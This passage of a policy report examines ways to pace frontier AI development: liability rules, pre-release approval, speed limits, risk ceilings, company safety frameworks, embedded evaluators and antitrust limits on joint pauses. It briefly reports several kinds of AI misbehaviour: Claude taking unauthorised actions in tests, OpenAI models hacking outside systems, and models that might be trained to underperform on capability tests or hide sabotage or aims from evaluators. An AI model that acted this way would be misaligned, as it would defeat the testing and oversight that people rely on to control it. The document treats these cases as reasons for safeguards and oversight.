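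A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence would not help the company in the six-month example if the tests it skipped would have revealed the fault. But it gives a company little reason to wait for safety research that does not exist yet, and waiting for that research may be the most valuable kind of delay for frontier AI. Countries have some freedom to reject the defence, and Finland does, according to the law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

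The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. It compensates only harm to individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its own losses from the break-in. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

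EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December. Late in the summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws and twelve that were further behind. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Where a country is late, victims generally cannot rely on the directive to sue a private company, so the same faulty model could expose its developer to a strict liability claim under the new rules in Germany but not yet in Austria.

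## Licences, pre-release approval and speed limits

Liability and taxes change what a release costs a company, but the company still chooses the release date. A government can instead require developers to hold a licence, require approval of each model before release, or limit how fast a developer scales up. These rules take effect before anyone is harmed, which matters most for accidents too large for any company to pay for. They also give the decision to a regulator, who may know less about the model than its developer does.

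### Mandatory testing

Developers and regulators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. Suppose a release would be worth $1 billion to a developer but might do $20 billion of damage to other people. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10% and the developer puts it at 2%. If the government charges the developer for whatever damage occurs, the developer expects to pay $400 million and releases the model. The regulator expects $2 billion of damage and would have held the model back.

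Guerreiro and colleagues model this disagreement. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the algorithm is, but exposes more people to the harm. Without regulation, the developer sometimes skips a trial that society would want. When it holds one, it enrols too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders. If the chance of learning grows with the square root of the group's size, a developer that puts the ratio of a trial's benefits to its downsides at twice the regulator's estimate will enrol four times as many people as the regulator would.

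After the trial, a tax could still stop a harmful release by taking all the revenue from it. But a tax that leads the average developer to enrol the right number of people in the trial leads optimistic developers to enrol too many and cautious ones too few. To adjust the tax for each developer, the regulator would have to observe that developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

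A legal limit on the size of the trial avoids this problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each enrols as many people as the limit allows. The regulator then looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The rule works even when the developer could not pay for the damage. If nobody could reverse the first release, the regulator would have to approve or forbid it on the existing evidence.

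This result assumes that the regulator's beliefs are right. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule blocks good AI models, and the calculation still counts this as a success. The developer in the model also charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, so it has no reason to move too slowly. A trial can reveal only the harms that appear in a small group. Several thousand ordinary customers would soon find a chatbot's false answers, but they might never try to use it to hack a hospital.

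### A limit that rises with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that best protects society when the regulator knows neither what a company has learned nor how much it cares about harm. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of a technology at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it controlled the company but had only its own information.

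The worst case for the regulator is a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the path the regulator would have chosen, and a company that goes as fast as the cap allows follows that path exactly. A company might also go slower. In the model, companies are more willing to take risks than society is, so a company that holds back has had bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and society gains from its caution too. The cap therefore does at least as well, on average, as direct control by the regulator.

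For example, a regulator might let a developer serve up to 10 million people this year and up to 50 million next year unless a problem appears. A developer with no private information serves 10 million, but one whose own tests reveal a flaw may stop at 2 million, which is better for the public than the regulator's plan.

The guarantee depends on the company wanting to expand at least as much as society wants it to. A company whose share of the harm is larger than its share of the benefit could stay far below the cap, and the cap cannot make it expand faster.

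The regulator has to observe the technology's scale and collect its own evidence about the danger, but it does not need to know the company's forecasts or motives. Counting users is fairly easy, but a cap on development would require someone inside the company to measure models that nobody outside has seen. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would have no reason to change later. That matters because a company that expects a regulator to give in has less reason to prepare for the rule.

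### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, applies the idea of a speed limit to companies' internal work. It lists four options and suggests starting with the simplest, then using either the second or the third while preparing for the fourth.

| Option | Example | What auditors check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models | Companies can prepare training data for later |
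| Minimum shares | 70% of computing for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips | Most of the extra time comes before models are very dangerous |
| Older models for research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models do the research | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may run a 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself | Estimates are subjective |

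*The AI Futures Project's options for slowing frontier development.*

Safety research and capability research often look alike, so under the second option a company could use its safety chips to improve its models. Requiring publication is meant to discourage this, because the company would pay the full cost of the work and then have to share the results with its rivals. But researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods, because publication would reveal them.

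The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best option if assessors can estimate risk well. A company could meet the ceiling by making its models safer instead of slowing down, for example by using a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share of computing applies equally to every company, so favouritism would be easier to spot.

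The example ceiling is also very permissive. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

American limits would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. It could also use the time to protect its models from theft, which might even lengthen its lead. A longer slowdown would need other countries to take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes persuading them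 by banning exports of advanced chips to any country without certified rules for frontier AI.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A government worried about both accidents and foreign rivals might promise to keep the risk below a ceiling and the delay short. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when it can keep both promises. As in Gan's racing model, the takeoff period to superhuman AI lasts 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows another 12 months, for a total of 30 months.

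The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% for all of them together. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.84 times. Each halving takes 2.94 months if a company puts all its chips into safety research. Reducing the danger to the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months, however the company arranges its work.

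The 17.2-month minimum fits within 30 months, but it would not if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30). If it were half as productive, the minimum would be 34.4 months and no rule could satisfy both promises.

Even the 57% figure is optimistic, because it leaves no chips for building the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could carry out. The company does only safety research for 12 months, then does the same development it would have done at full speed. By then its stock of chips has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of them instead of half, and the company can keep using the rest for safety research.

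| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both? | Customers' loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the assumed level | No | – |
| 57–69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% of the value of services |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

*What a regulator can promise in Gan's scenario. The losses are for the cheapest plan of this kind.*

The 13% loss thus comes from guarding against the possibility that safety research works less well than expected. Better evidence about the research's productivity would reduce the loss from making the promise. But the assumed productivity is only a judgement, which Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's guess that a good system of risk limits would reduce the risk from 75% at full speed to about 40%.

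A ceiling on monthly risk also does little to limit the total risk. A hazard that stayed at 4.9% a month for 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plans in the table have a total risk of only about 8% because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

If the regulator drops the deadline, a ceiling keeps the monthly risk fixed and lets the delay vary. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum computing shares fix the dates and let the risk vary. If safety research achieved nothing, these shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous models. A rule that only older models may do AI research would raise it by 16.8 points.

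Gan also compares the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 points. A ceiling's effect ranges from raising that chance by 24 points to lowering it by 74. A regulator who knows little about safety research therefore has a reason to begin with minimum shares, even if a ceiling would be better in theory.

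The best time for a pause depends on the same unknowns. Bostrom recommends developing quickly and then pausing just before deployment. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the start, because what researchers learn then helps make every later model safer. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became obsolete, it would be better to start the pause after about nine months.

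### What existing laws require

American state laws on frontier AI require much less than any of these proposals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

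None of these duties requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before a release. The penalties are also small compared with what a developer could gain by releasing early. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about a thousandth of the $1.1 billion that a three-month head start was worth in the earlier calculation. Disclosure may still help regulators set a speed limit later, because it gives them some of the evidence they would need.

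The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some uses of AI outright. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Articles 57 and 60 also provide for testing before full deployment, including in regulatory sandboxes, but companies can choose whether to enter a sandbox, whereas the trials in the economic model are compulsory. General-purpose models do not need approval before release, but Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to a power to stop a release. The Commission would normally use this power after customers already had the model, and the company could still sell the model elsewhere or use it internally.

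### A power to block releases

Anthropic supported the three state laws while the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers, to limit political favouritism.

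A pre-release test will sometimes pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It blocks 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. If each dangerous model would do $10 billion more harm than good, and each mistaken rejection costs society $1 billion, the test saves $400 billion and costs $95 billion. But if only 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, it saves $80 billion and costs $99 billion, so society would be better off without it. The test breaks even when about 12 in 1,000 models are dangerous.

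Regulators may lean towards caution, because the public can see an accident caused by an approved model but not the benefits of a rejected one. Amodei worries about this in medicine. In one essay, he asks for strict approval of AI models but faster approval of drugs developed with AI, since a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the existing system.

A deadline for the regulator would limit delay, but it could also make approval meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on these grounds. Under the framework, a government centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. The developer could release the model if the evaluation was late, so the rule's strength would depend on the centre's staffing. A regulator that could block releases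 might still rush its reviews near a deadline, as American drug reviewers appear to have done.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Scientific American reports that sceptics read Anthropic's dramatic warnings as business strategy. If approval cost $50 million per model, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, but a startup with $100 million in revenue would pay half of it. Exempting models below a computing threshold would protect most small companies, though not a new rival trying to reach the frontier. In some models of the AI race, fewer frontier companies would make a catastrophe less likely, but customers would probably pay higher prices.

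Like Anthropic, OpenAI has asked for government rules. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published by OpenAI, argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should determine the pace of AI. In Gan's racing model, companies themselves gain from a common limit, so their support for a rule they would have to obey does not prove that the rule is bad. Their support is still a reason to check who would write the tests and how a competitor could challenge the results.

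### Rules for models inside the company

A power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and it might encourage companies to keep their best models for their own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes rules that also cover unreleased models. The essay lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

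According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Parekh explains that the government could also stop a training run, and considers the combined powers close to a licence to train. In September, Amodei suggested limiting either the computing power used for capability research or the capabilities of models without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the limit on capabilities, because a company can earn permission to continue by making its models safer.

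The drawback is that capability is hard to measure. Auditors can count chips, but a company could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger the limit. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's research for signs of cheating. Both methods require extensive access to the company.

The proposed speed limit is simpler. Parekh reports that it would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. If a company finished a new model every ten weeks, its researchers would spend most of their time working with models one or two versions old. The wait would give evaluators weeks to look for sabotage or hidden aims before the model could influence its successor.

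The wait is still only a quarter to a third of the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. It would not stop researchers from using older models or improving AI by other means, and it would not keep a dangerous model contained while evaluators examined it.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He adds, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping liability would give developers a reason to act on dangers that the official tests miss. A company that released a model it knew had a serious flaw would still risk paying for the damage, even if the model had passed every test.

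## Company commitments and industry agreements

No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release, so companies have set most limits on speed themselves. These limits include written policies, single decisions to wait, and one agreement signed at the White House. A promise to hold back is most useful when rivals and the public can rely on it, which depends on how the company made it.

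### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment has a clear trigger, so everyone can tell when it applies. Outsiders can observe whether the company keeps it. The company faces consequences for breaking it and cannot easily rewrite it.

Suppose a company has promised three months of outside testing, and breaking the promise would earn it $1.1 billion, the earlier estimate of what a three-month head start is worth. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, a self-interested company would keep the promise only if getting caught would cost it more than $2.2 billion. But if it could amend its policy the day before the launch and lose only $100 million from bad publicity, it would do that instead, and the larger penalty would not delay the launch.

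A promise can also be too rigid. If new tests show that a model is safer than its developer feared, a fixed delay only deprives users of it. Ideally, a company could change its rules because of new evidence about danger but not because of competition. These reasons are hard to separate in practice, because a rival's release can change both the danger and the commercial stakes.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

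A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

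The old rule therefore passed the first test but failed the last. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic had reserved the right to change the rule, but concludes that from then on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He also thinks the earlier, softly binding version did a lot of good, because Anthropic had treated breaking it as a serious matter.

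OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes a provision, added in April 2025, that lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the overall risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

This makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent fewer crimes if criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, since each poorly controlled model adds to the danger. Under the provision, one careless company could also lower standards at another, much as players in the race experiment matched their opponents' risks.

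Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The fine is as small as New York's, and penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones that are hard to violate.

Many AI companies' safety frameworks are vague. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

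Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring guide to assess 16 companies' public disclosures against eight earlier commitments, made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it also gets zero. Undisclosed protection still does little to reassure rivals, though, because outsiders cannot check that the company kept its promise.

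### Waiting without a rule

Anthropic gave up its pause rule but later delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. CNN's Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

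The delay shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it. But because Anthropic decided case by case, no rival could have predicted the delay and planned its own pace around it. In models where companies restrain each other, much of the restraint depends on such predictions. An earlier pause was closer to a rule. After Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic stopped some training and reassigned staff, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes.

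Anthropic has a standing rule that it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The length of the wait is clear, and evaluators inside the company could check that the rule is followed. If a new model arrives every ten weeks and makes research 10% faster than the last one did, waiting two weeks to use it reduces research output by about 2%. The rule is therefore easy to keep, but it will hardly slow the company down. Its value depends on what inspectors can find in two weeks, and some testers of GPT-4 needed two months to discover certain dangerous abilities.

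Restricted release, as with Claude Mythos, needs less enforcement than the other commitments because it can cover its own costs and because excluded customers know they have no access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside observation has improved the most. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

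In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison with banks, where examiners are present because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the people beside them will eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators paid the same will depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

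METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It has twice publicly criticised Anthropic's reports on automated research while relying on the company for access. However, Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's November assessment, and evaluators cannot order a delay. Their presence may be their strongest source of influence, because a company that sent them away would alarm its customers, investors and regulators. This gives the company a reason to let them stay even when their reports are unwelcome.

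Amodei expects competition to spread such practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies soon become interested in it. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which fits this account, but OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei accepts that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad bargain, because rivals copy the speed along with the safety practices, and even the best practices so far are inadequate.

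### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

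Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the last layer of the accord, such warnings should reach directors as well as executives.

The accord is weak as a commitment on speed. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop or release models, so nothing in it would trigger a delay. Gan points out that companies don't have to publish the audit results, and the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves open whether the four layers could become law, but Gan notes that even then each company would still choose its own speed.

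A company that publicly promised these controls and did not provide them might face consequences under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Such enforcement would punish the company for a false statement about safety, not for a hasty release.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

A company's ownership can also work as a commitment if it gives someone without a financial interest the power to block the company's decisions. Anthropic's public-benefit status alone does not do this, because it leaves those decisions to the directors.

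The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only indirect power. The directors it elects could order a delay or replace the chief executive, but that takes time, and the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release, and directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. OpenAI cannot drop these terms as easily as it can edit its own framework. But at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of those who could stop a launch were also responsible for the business.

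| Commitment | Clear trigger | Outside observation | Cost of breaking it | Hard to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old pause rule | Mostly | Limited | Reputation | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Partly | Limited until November 2026 | Reputation, small fines | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Embedded evaluators | Reputation | No |
| Restricted release | Partly | Yes | Reputation | No |
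| Embedded evaluators | Does not apply | Yes, with redactions | Reputation | No |
| White House accord | No | Auditors, who need not publish | Reputation | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's veto | No, the committee judges | Limited | Legal action by the states | Fairly |

*Four tests of credibility applied to the main voluntary commitments.*

### Who gains from a joint slowdown

The main argument for slowing down together is that promises by single companies are weak. Critics reply that the leading companies would profit from a joint slowdown. The Korean news site iNews24, summarising a Wall Street Journal analysis of September 2026, explains that less competition would let AI companies save on training while still earning money from existing products. That would especially suit a company about to sell shares. Safety standards shaped by the leaders could also keep out startups. David Sacks, an adviser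 to President Trump, said that companies should not pretend their motives are altruistic. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic.

Developers can have a financial motive to agree to a slowdown. Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it on development. If only one halves its spending, it loses customers to the other, but if both do, each keeps its customers and saves $5 billion. Suppose also that users lose $15 billion because better models arrive later. That loss exceeds the companies' combined gain of $10 billion, so society is worse off unless the slowdown reduces expected harm by more than $5 billion. If it reduces expected harm by $30 billion, society gains $25 billion. The companies profit equally whether society gains or loses, so their support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it is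 a good idea.

The form of a slowdown affects how much it would benefit the companies. A limit on research that left them free to compete on price and service would protect them less than an agreement to delay products. Some of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use the freed chips for customers, which would pass part of the gain to users. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would let followers catch up, weakening the leaders' advantage. But in an essay on self-improving AI, Anthropic warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Here the leaders' safety argument supports the same rule that would benefit them commercially, so that rule deserves particular scrutiny.

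Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it has supported regulation despite accusations of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz thinks the record shows that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Amodei also wrote in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

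### When slowing down becomes collusion

Sacks also suggested that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States, where Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", without considering any justification. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat a joint pause the same way.

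The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on it, other developers would pause work on similar models, and all would resume after meeting safety thresholds. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers four versions. If each company decides independently whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, the risk is considerable. If each signs separately with the same auditor, they have a better case for being judged under the rule of reason, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

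Companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent catastrophes that would mostly hurt bystanders, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

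A binding promise, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would all make a joint pause more credible, but they would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Fear of such a lawsuit may already limit cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, and Lawfare suggests that legal worries may have been the reason. The accord does not set a pace, but a law firm that Gan cites says even its regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

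On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement to slow down, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also allege that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July.

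The plaintiffs have identified a real gap, since companies that choose a pace together have no reason to consider what users lose. Proving an agreement will be harder, because courts do not treat rivals as conspirators merely for acting alike, and public support for a proposal is not necessarily a deal to carry it out. Subscribers seeking damages would also have to show a loss, but both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models about two months after the alleged agreement.

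None of the four companies immediately commented on the lawsuit. Amodei had raised the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive replied at the time that the company welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. A law that required every developer to stop at specified thresholds would avoid the antitrust problem, but Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass one. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could help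 sooner. Felstead recommends that the guidance explain when a court should weigh the benefits of a joint pause instead of condemning the pause automatically.
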